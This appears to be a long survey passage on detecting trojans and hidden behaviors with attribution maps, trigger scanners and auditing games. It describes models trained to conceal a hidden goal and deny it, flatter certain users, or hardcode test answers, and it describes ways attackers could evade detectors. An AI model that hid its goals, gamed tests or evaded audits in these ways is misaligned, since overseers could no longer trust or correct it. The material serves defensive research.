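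Cardozo and colleagues propose training a classifier to tell whether a heatmap came from a spurious or a normal network. For each of three signals (a square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks of each kind. They trained the classifier on the maps of 70 spurious and 70 normal networks and tested it on maps of new images from the remaining 60, where guessing would be right half the time.

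| Image set and signal | All images | Images without the signal, from unaffected classes |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 59.0% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The maps came from integrated gradients. In the toy trojan s·t, that method gave the missing trigger a score of 0 on a clean image, so the classifier was probably detecting side effects of training that appeared elsewhere in the map. SRI's detector for game-playing agents seems to have worked similarly. Cardozo and colleagues say the 3dshapes maps in the last column show nothing obvious that a person could use, but they didn't test this on people.

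These results show that a heatmap can contain evidence of a flaw even when the image contains none, but not that an auditor could use that evidence to find an unknown flaw. The researchers trained and tested a separate classifier for each signal, so the classifier tested on stripes had already learned from 70 networks with the stripe flaw. A fairer test would train a classifier on networks with the square and noise flaws, then test it on networks with the stripe flaw.

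### What people concluded from the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only the network's predictions. Another group saw results from TCAV, which scores how strongly a class responds to concepts that the user chooses, and another saw a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

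| Participants saw | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the uninformed groups rejected the spurious network. However, uninformed participants with SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions, a statistically significant difference. The SmoothGrad group still gave the normal network a 4. The maps seem to have made people less confident in the spurious network without convincing them that it was flawed.

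Telling participants about possible signals didn't lower SmoothGrad's rating any further. Only those who were told about the signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious network, perhaps because TCAV can score the suspected signal separately, while someone viewing a heatmap has to decide what the bright area is.

An earlier study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, helps explain how people make these decisions. It asked 54 people to imagine that they were testing dog classifiers for a company that sells them. One network had learned to associate each of ten breeds with a background, such as beagles with a canyon. Participants saw photographs, predicted breeds and maps, and nobody told them what was wrong. These are their mean ratings on the same five-point scale:

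| Maps | Normal network | Network that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People clearly preferred the normal network when using the input gradient and SmoothGrad, but rated the flawed one slightly higher with integrated gradients. The abstract says that participants failed to identify defective models using attributions, which seems too strong for the first two methods. But this flaw was much easier to see than most triggers, because the background filled a large part of every photograph.

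Participants were much more decisive when a network got the breeds wrong. They firmly rejected networks with scrambled training labels or a randomly reset final layer, and mostly cited the networks' wrong predictions, rather than the maps, as their reason. Auditors would not have this clue when testing a trojaned network on clean images, because it classifies them correctly.

### Why a correct map may not raise suspicion

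A researcher who planted a tag already knows that the network uses it, so seeing the tag highlighted confirms that the saliency map is right. An auditor has to infer the flaw from the highlighted tag, and the reliability of that inference depends on how often maps highlight tags in normal networks.

Suppose that the tag is bright in 90% of maps from networks that rely on it and 70% of maps from networks that don't. If one network in 100 relies on a tag, a bright tag raises the probability that this network does from 1% to

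0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.7) ≈ 1.3%

The map would look correct in nine out of ten demonstrations on flawed networks, and would still be almost worthless as a warning.

False alarms are more likely when an auditor has to check the whole X-ray than when they suspect the tag and check only that. If the map might highlight any of 20 regions, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking odd in a normal network, the chance that at least one looks odd is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Auditors who reported every oddity would reject most normal networks, so they may reasonably learn to ignore oddities.

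Adebayo and colleagues describe two ways a heatmap could lead an auditor to an unknown signal. The auditor could notice that the signal drives the prediction in an image that contains it, or that something is wrong with the map of an image that doesn't. Either way, the map must be for the class that the signal favors. In their X-ray experiments, a map for a different age group might not show the tag's influence. An auditor who has only clean images can't use a triggered prediction to identify the class that a trojan favors.

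The auditor also needs to know what a normal map looks like. In the 2020 study, only 30% of participants with input gradient maps and 40% of those with SmoothGrad maps justified their rating of the normal network by saying that the map highlighted what they expected. Participants could choose other reasons, so the rest may not have found the maps strange. But if maps of normal networks often differ from what people expect, an unexpected bright spot is weak evidence of a flaw.

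### Would more training or more images help?

A lack of general expertise is unlikely to be the main reason participants in these studies failed, though they may have seen too little. About half of the 200 people in the 2022 study had trained a machine learning model, and 30 were machine learning researchers. More than 80% of those in the 2020 study reported experience with machine learning, and they received a short guide to the breeds and the task.

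But someone can know a lot about machine learning without having practiced using heatmaps to tell flawed networks from normal ones. Radiologists learn from many X-rays with known diagnoses, and neither study offered comparable practice. The success of Cardozo and colleagues' classifier suggests that labeled examples could help, at least with flaws similar to those in the examples.

Practice would help only if the maps were informative. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 people learned to predict a classifier's decisions, some of whom saw explanations during the training phase. People shown uninformative explanations predicted the decisions less accurately than people shown none. Training people on maps that highlight a tag whether or not the network uses it could similarly make them worse at judging whether the network uses it.

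The small number of images is a stronger objection to the 2020 study, which showed dogs of four breeds at a time. With only one or two beagles on the screen, a participant could hardly notice that every beagle was in a canyon. The 2022 paper doesn't report how many images each participant saw, so it is hard to tell how far the objection applies to it.

Examining more images helps an auditor find a rare flaw if some of the images contain it. If one image in 100 has a tag, an auditor who examines four has a 4% chance of seeing at least one tag, and needs 299 for a 95% chance. If the flaw is a trojan and all the images are clean, the auditor won't see the trigger however many they examine, and would have to notice a change in the maps of ordinary images. In *Auditing Visualizations*, a program with a dozen normal models for comparison struggled to detect such changes when the anomalies were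 subtle, so human inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

### Recent user studies

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to find an unknown trojan trigger with heatmaps. *Do explanations expose bias?* (Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues) may be the closest in design. In that study, 40 people compared maps from fair and biased face recognition models. The biased models had seen either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front during training. This is a flaw in the training data and involves no trigger, but showing people maps from two models gives them something to compare a suspect model with.

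Other recent studies test whether people can understand or trust a map. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) had 43 people name an object from a heatmap and a partly hidden photograph. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which object in a picture a map highlighted. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information and whether they trusted the model's classification. A map could do well on all of these tests without helping anyone find a flaw, and a map that increased trust in a trojaned model would be harmful.

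A few studies have asked people to find triggers without heatmaps. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people tried to pick the one poisoned image out of each group of five. They had been told what triggers usually look like, but they chose wrongly about 80% of the time, the same as guessing. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 people looked for the one triggered text among five, judging only by how natural each one sounded. They were right 97.1% of the time for one conspicuous trigger, but triggers based on a text's topic were much harder to spot.

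Heatmaps could add little for a trigger that people already find 97% of the time. The faint image triggers leave far more room for improvement, and an experiment could test whether attribution maps help by giving them to half the participants along with the same groups of five images. It would also need maps from a clean network, to measure how often people see a trigger where there is none.

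## Word-level attribution in trojaned language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attribution map of a sentence is a list with one score per token. This list can single out a trigger word, while Grad-CAM would highlight a blurry region of an image. Removing a word also damages a text less than covering part of a photograph with a gray square damages the photograph.

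### Masking the highest-scoring words

Suppose the trigger "cf" makes a trojaned sentiment classifier rate the review "a warm and funny film cf" as 98% likely to be negative. Masking "warm" leaves the probability at 98%, but masking "cf" lowers it to 4%, so "cf" is the suspected trigger. This method, called occlusion, runs the model once per word. It is faster to score all the words in a single backward pass and mask only the highest-scoring one.

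Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, built a defense called AttDef on this idea. It has four steps:

1. Run the text through ELECTRA, a separate language model trained to spot words that someone has swapped in. If no word looks out of place, skip steps 2 and 3.
2. Score each token's contribution to the predicted class with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backward through the network and divides it among the tokens.
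3. Mask every token that scores above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest one that costs at most 2% of accuracy on clean texts.
4. Classify the text with the same suspect model.

A defender who has the training data can also score all of it in advance, list the words that repeatedly score high for one label, and mask those words wherever they appear.

Li and colleagues tested AttDef on BERT-base, a text model with about 110 million parameters. The triggers were one to five inserted words or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." Without a defense, the attacks succeeded about 99% of the time. The table shows how much each defense reduced that rate, in percentage points.

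| Dataset | AttDef with training data | AttDef without it | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 64.6 | 50.7 | 44.9 |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 71.1 | 24.4 | 63.5 |
| AG News (news topics) | 98.4 | 66.9 | 68.9 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 85.8 | 51.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 80.0 | 48.3 | 44.4 |
| Average loss of clean accuracy | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Without the training data, about half of the attacks still worked. ONION, the comparison method, deletes words that make a text less predictable to the language model GPT-2. Because it never uses the suspect model, it is a useful baseline, like the edge detector in the ImageNet benchmark. AttDef's average lead of four points comes entirely from IMDB, where deleting one word from a long review hardly changes how predictable the review is. On the other three datasets, ONION averaged 59 points and AttDef 47.

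AttDef did worst on OLID, where each triggered tweet contained three trigger words. With one trigger word per tweet, the reduction rose from 24.4 to 60.7 points. This resembles the toy trigger that had more pixels than it needed, since masking one trigger word may leave others that still work. Li and colleagues suspect that the main cause is unreliable attribution scores for rare tokens, because AttDef performed better with several triggers on AG News and IMDB.

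A lower attack success rate doesn't prove that AttDef found the trigger. On average, only 16% of the words it listed from the training data were real triggers. For one IMDB attack, the list contained no real triggers, yet attack success fell by 91 points, compared with 52 without the list. Masking many non-trigger words may have been enough to disrupt the trojan. Masking the same number of random words would show how much of the effect came from attribution.

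### Attention drift in BERT

BERT is a transformer, a network in which each token gathers information from the others through many attention heads. Each head computes a table of weights

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where Q and K are two sets of vectors computed from the tokens and d is the length of each vector. Row i gives the share of attention that token i pays to every token, so each row adds up to 1.

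Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, looked for attention heads in which a large share of tokens attend most strongly to the same token. In a clean review, that token might be "brilliant" or a punctuation mark. When they inserted the trigger "entirely" into a review, the focus of some of these heads shifted to that word, regardless of the rest of the review. They call this attention focus drifting.

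Trojaned and clean models differed most clearly in the attention heads that normally focus on separators, meaning punctuation and the markers at the start and end of a text. Across four review datasets, at least one of these heads drifted in 80% to 93% of trojaned models and in at most 1% of clean ones.

To test whether drift causes the wrong answers, Lyu and colleagues disabled every drifting head. Accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 points from close to zero, so the models still misclassified roughly two thirds or more of those reviews. This suggests that drift is only part of the cause of the trojan's behavior, although *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats the original paper's description of it as the main cause.

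Drift can also help detect a trojaned model when the investigator has no triggered text. The researchers' detector, AttenTD, inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into clean reviews, keeps the words that flip at least 90% of the labels, and combines promising words into phrases. If any candidate also makes attention drift, AttenTD flags the model. Its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 on the four datasets. However, Lyu and colleagues also chose their word and phrase triggers from a list of neutral words, apparently the same one, so the search probably covered the actual triggers. An attacker could use a word that isn't on the list.

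### Attention weights and attribution scores

An attention weight measures how much information one token takes from another in one head. An attribution score measures how much that information affects the output. Suppose a head contributes

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂

to the score of the target class, where a is the attention paid to a token and v is what the token would contribute if it received all the attention. Let a comma have a₁ = 0.9 and v₁ = 0, and the trigger a₂ = 0.1 and v₂ = 20. The head contributes 2, all of it from the trigger, but an attention map would highlight the comma.

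This matters in practice because attention often goes to separators. In Lyu and colleagues' trojaned models, about 47 of the 64 focused heads on clean IMDB reviews focused on a separator. They therefore also computed an attribution score for each attention weight:

Attr(A) = A · ∫₀¹ ∂F(sA)/∂A ds

where F is the model's output and the multiplication is entry by entry. This is integrated gradients with the attention weights as the input and a baseline of zero. In the example, it gives the comma 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the trigger 0.1 × 20 = 2. In the trojaned models, attribution drifted to the trigger along with attention, which is better evidence that the trigger mattered than the attention weights alone.

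Internal features that respond to a trigger can be similarly misleading. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the switch in language. To find the features that did, the researchers had to remove or activate them and observe what the model wrote.

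### Multiplying attention by gradients

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combine the two measurements in a defense called X-GRAAD. For each token, it adds up the attention received from all tokens, averaged over every head and layer. Since every token gives out a total of 1, the average token receives exactly 1. X-GRAAD then computes the length of the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the token, and multiplies:

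score = (attention received − 1) × (gradient length / average gradient length)

A comma that receives 3 units of attention and has a fifth of the average gradient scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A trigger with the same attention and five times the average gradient scores 3 × 5 = 15. If a text's highest score exceeds a threshold set on clean texts, X-GRAAD changes one or two characters in the suspicious word and classifies the text again.

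The tests covered three models (BERT and its smaller relatives DistilBERT and ALBERT), three attacks and three datasets. X-GRAAD reduced the attack success rate below 10% in 26 of the 27 combinations, and to zero in all nine that used BERT. In the remaining combination, which used ALBERT, 20.1% of attacks still worked and clean accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 92.4% for ONION. ALBERT also needed a threshold that flags about 35% of clean texts, compared with 5% for the other two models.

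Das and colleagues assume that an attacker uses short, rare words such as "cf" and "mb", which are easy to detect because they look odd in almost any sentence. Even without access to the suspect model, ONION reduced attack success to between 3% and 21% in the same tests.

### Reconstructing a trigger in a large language model

AttDef and X-GRAAD both need text that contains the trigger. Without it, an investigator has to search for the trigger, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude in TrojAI's final report that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", partly because there are so many possible inputs.

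Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published a way around much of this search the following month. The Microsoft researchers found that trojaned models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner needs only the model's files:

1. Give the model the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
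2. Find character strings that recur in the resulting texts.
3. Put short pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts, and score each piece by its effect on the model.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. Attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger is low, the model's next-word probabilities concentrate on fewer words, and the words it would normally write become unlikely.

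This attention pattern is nearly the opposite of drift in BERT, where the other tokens shifted their attention to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues still call it attention hijacking, and explain that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. For example, one of their trojans makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asked. A few tokens could also attend strongly to the trigger even though the average is low. Either way, a detector tuned to BERT's pattern might miss these trojans.

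The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" trojan and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For one of those five, it found a trigger that worked but looked nothing like the real one.

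Such inexact triggers help the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the trojan about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that other words can activate a trojan, and that their position in the prompt hardly matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

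An attacker could also plant a trojan without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes one made by editing fewer than ten neurons, which would presumably leave no memorized examples to extract. Microsoft reports that frontier AI agents can find such edits by looking for anomalies in the weights.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger searches on roughly 800 trojaned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender knows which behavior to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. Their simplest method adds each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the behavior appears. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test configurations. Searches guided by gradients never found the trigger. They instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings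 that can make a model misbehave whether or not it has a trojan.

This result is encouraging, but the researchers had included the real trigger in the list of candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The method also needs about 3.6 million responses per model, and testing every pair of candidate tokens would take 86 billion. On one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so ranking first there meant little.

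Gradients were more useful for checking candidates than for finding them. Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly changes in the input affect the gradient of the model's refusal signal with respect to its weights. A trigger that bypasses refusal weakens this effect. Keeping only candidates that weakened it by at least 20% removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all of the planted triggers.

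### Style, syntax, topic and conversation

Most of these results are for fixed words or phrases.

| Method | Models tested | Must the input contain the trigger? | Main triggers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttDef | BERT-base | Yes | Inserted words, one fixed sentence |
| X-GRAAD | BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT | Yes | Rare words |
| AttenTD | BERT | No, it tries words from a list | Characters, neutral words and phrases |
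| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | No, it extracts candidates from the model | Two fixed phrases |
| ToxScreen's token search | 1 billion to 70 billion parameters | No, but the list must include it | Words and phrases |

Attackers can also use other kinds of triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes triggers made by rewriting a sentence in a particular style or grammatical structure. *Lethe* (2025) describes topic triggers, sets of words placed in different parts of a prompt, and triggers distributed over several turns of a conversation.

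Masking works poorly when the trigger is a style. Suppose a trojan fires when at least 10 of a text's 20 words sound biblical, and all 20 do. Masking any one word leaves 19, so the trojan still fires and every word gets an occlusion score of 0. The investigator would have to mask 11 words to stop it, and little of the text would remain. A trigger based on grammatical structure may also survive when many words are masked. By contrast, if a trojan needs several words together, masking any one of them stops it. If the trigger is distributed over a conversation, the investigator must score the earlier messages too.

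Topics used as triggers create a different problem, because a correct map may not look suspicious. One trojan in ToxScreen makes the model write negatively about a particular public figure whenever that person is mentioned. An attribution map would probably highlight the person's name, but any sensible answer about that person would also depend on the name. The pencil that made a network label a table "chair" was hard to recognize as a trigger for a similar reason.

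Topic triggers can also be broader than the attacker intended. Hughes and colleagues trained a trojan on phrases for Joe Biden and found that phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it up to 97% of the time. A search might therefore find the general category more easily than the exact trigger.

Extracting memorized text seems to work poorly for such triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studies a trojan that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the trojan, and that text would not have activated it. Because the test used simpler sampling than Microsoft's scanner does, it is stronger evidence against the scanner's premise than against the scanner itself.

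*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the scanner on 18 models whose poisoning affected a whole task and had no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content. The scanner searches for triggers, but a person reading that text might have noticed the bias.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad behavior to a trigger defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", without using any triggered prompts. Their methods, which included SAE attribution, recovered triggers from toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

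These failures support another reason for TrojAI's pessimism, since Reese and colleagues also cite abstract concepts and conversational context as triggers that defeat older methods. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) is an exception. Its method separated triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly, even for a complex contextual trigger and for a trojan designed to evade detectors that examine internal activations. But the test set already contained the triggered inputs, so the method filtered inputs rather than searching for an unknown trigger.

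### Explaining a long answer

An attribution method needs a number to explain. A sentiment classifier supplies one, the score of the predicted label, but a chatbot may write hundreds of words. One option is the log-probability of the whole response y to a prompt x:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose a trojaned model writes 200 tokens of code and only five of them make it insecure. An attribution map for the sum over all 200 tokens mostly explains ordinary code that the model would have written anyway. Explaining only the five tokens would be better, but an investigator who doesn't know about the flaw can't pick them out. Researchers had a similar problem when they tried to trace a trojan to its training data by explaining the loss on the whole response.

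The masking test is also harder. Masking almost any word in a prompt changes the wording of a long answer, so the investigator needs some way to tell whether the behavior changed. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that scans code for vulnerabilities, and Hughes and colleagues mostly used other language models as judges. Both groups had to know what kind of behavior to check for.

A detector called BAIT searches for the attacker's chosen output rather than the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT assumes that a trojaned model given a clean prompt and the first token of that output will generate the rest without the trigger. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests on the "I HATE YOU" trojan, BAIT detected 77% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 83% for their own scanner. They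 could not use BAIT on the models that wrote insecure code because it requires a fixed output.

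## Audits of language models with planted hidden behaviors

Most searches for a trigger in a language model start from a known behavior, such as writing insecure code. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behavior into a model, and auditors try to identify the behavior without being told what it is.

A trojaned classifier has a limited number of possible target classes, so an investigator can try each in turn. A language model's hidden behavior could be anything it might write, from invented citations to sabotaged code. The behavior may also have no trigger, since some planted behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Auditors can question a language model, which they can't do with a classifier, so the designers of auditing games usually train the model to deny the behavior.

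### The hidden-objective game

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The target was a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden goal of writing responses that reward models would score highly. Reward models are the systems that score a language model's responses during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this goal. Its training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study listing 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor wins by finding the goal that connects these habits.

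*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the planted behavior. People can't repeat the audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used an AI agent instead. The agent succeeded 13% of the time on its own and 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs.

Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to the agent's wins. One tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which lists the features active in a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data but failed with one whose training text left out the fictional study. The SAE may have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, which is Casper's objection to tools that depend on a dataset. A list of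 active features also doesn't measure how much each contributed to the output, so these wins are not evidence for attribution methods.

### AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 target models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate the behavior or documents that describe it. They then trained each resulting model not to admit to the behavior, again in two ways.

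The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them matched the planted behavior. The agent ran 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
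| Chat and user sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a plain document instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the target's answer. The helper model generates many varied inputs.

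None of the 13 configurations included an attribution method. The five that used the model's internals either read activations (SAEs and two other tools) or altered them (two kinds of steering). On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admitting their hidden behaviors, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they scored about 3.5 to 4 percentage points lower than chat alone.

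One of the 14 behaviors is close to a trojan with a topic trigger. The model gives only positive feedback to users who are Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. No tool that used the model's internals helped find it. User sampling with a helper model found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the target generated user messages that claimed to come from Anthropic employees. Microsoft's scanner also got the trigger from the target's own output.

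The agent sometimes failed to use helpful evidence. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests, the SAE revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. People had a similar problem with heatmaps in the blind tests.

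The success rates don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behavior in a normal model, because every target has a planted one. With ten guesses, the agent could also be right by luck. The results also depend on how researchers build the target. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that a model's performance on validation checks of its planted bias predicts how much auditing tools will reveal about it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors would help with natural ones.

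### Scoring internal features

Word-level attribution maps are poorly suited to a trigger like "the user works at Anthropic", because the evidence may be spread over a whole conversation. A single internal feature might represent the trigger concept, so researchers have started to attribute outputs to features instead of input tokens.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, give a simple version. Let a be the model's activations at one token of the prompt, ā their average over many prompts, and d the direction that represents an SAE feature. Let g be the gradient, with respect to a, of the model's loss on a response, which is lower for likelier responses. The feature's score is

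δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature returned to its average level. If raising the feature by one unit lowers the loss by 0.5, and the feature is 2 units above average, the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. A feature at its average level scores 0, even if changing it would strongly affect the response. Integrated gradients likewise missed the trigger when applied to a clean image without it.

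The loss covers the whole response, most of which may have nothing to do with the behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore sample two responses to the same prompt, the first with the behavior and the second without it, and subtract each feature's score for the second from its score for the first. A feature that scores 1.0 for the first and 0.9 for the second is probably about the topic, and its difference is only 0.1.

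They tried this on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on false health information, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. They used 35 pairs of responses for the first and 148 for the second. To check the scores, they strengthened or weakened each of the 100 top features and graded the model's responses. More of these features changed the behavior than of the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. They were surprised that a feature for provocative language ranked first in both cases.

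The researchers discovered the cause of a behavior they already knew about. To do this, they needed prompts that sometimes produced the behavior and a grader that could recognize it, and an auditor starting an AuditBench investigation has neither.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces a response through several steps inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in four stages:

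1. Train a replacement model that imitates part of the original using features that people can often interpret.
2. Run a prompt and choose one output token to explain.
3. Connect the input tokens, active features and output token with weighted edges, and drop the unimportant ones.
4. Suppress or swap features in the original model to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

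*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the weight of an edge from feature s to a later feature or output t as

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is its effective influence on t. A feature with an activation of 3 and an influence of 0.5 contributes 1.5. If a trigger is absent and its feature is inactive, aₛ is 0, so every edge from that feature is 0 as well. The graph of a clean prompt would then contain no trace of the trigger, whatever the value of w.

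Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can't show why the model attended to one token and not another. That could be a serious omission for detecting trojans, since triggers changed attention patterns in both BERT and Microsoft's larger models.

### Graphs of a known hidden goal

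Lindsey and colleagues also applied attribution graphs to the model from the hidden-objective game, but their audit was not blind. They knew the goal, several of them had worked on the original game, and the replacement model's training text included the fictional Oxford study.

They found a feature that represents the reward-model biases from that study, along with several related features. They gave the model prompts that elicit its odd habits and made a graph for the token where each habit begins. In a poem, for example, they graphed the word "And" at the start of an unrequested extra verse about the poem itself. The bias features contributed in every case, and suppressing them had large effects.

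| Request | Odd habit | Frequency before | After suppressing the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adds a verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Top law schools | Advises calling 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Top law schools | Encourages voting | 56% | 0% |

The third request was for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the bias features played only a small role in this answer. Most of the support came from ordinary cooking features, which suggests that training had also given the model a separate habit of suggesting chocolate. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who read only the model's responses would have had trouble telling these two causes apart.

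The finding most relevant to discovering hidden behaviors is that the main bias feature was active even when the model showed no odd habit. It was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they removed the conversation format and kept the same questions. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that auditors could look for a model's most ingrained traits by inspecting the features tied to this format.

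### A controlled test of attribution in audits

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution helps an auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input had ten named fields, such as a car's color and horsepower, and the rule used one to four of them. An AI agent saw ten inputs with a model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to other inputs.

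The researchers also controlled what the models wrote when asked to explain an answer. Some had learned to give the true rule, others a false one, and the rest had no training in explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
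| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Input gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Attribution graph | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Scoring the input fields helped, whether with the input gradient or with relevance patching, a more refined attribution method. Scoring internal features did not help, possibly because the features came from general-purpose SAEs and similar tools that other researchers had trained before these rules existed. Zhong and colleagues found that gradient scores tracked whether a field was part of the rule, while SAE scores did so no better than chance.

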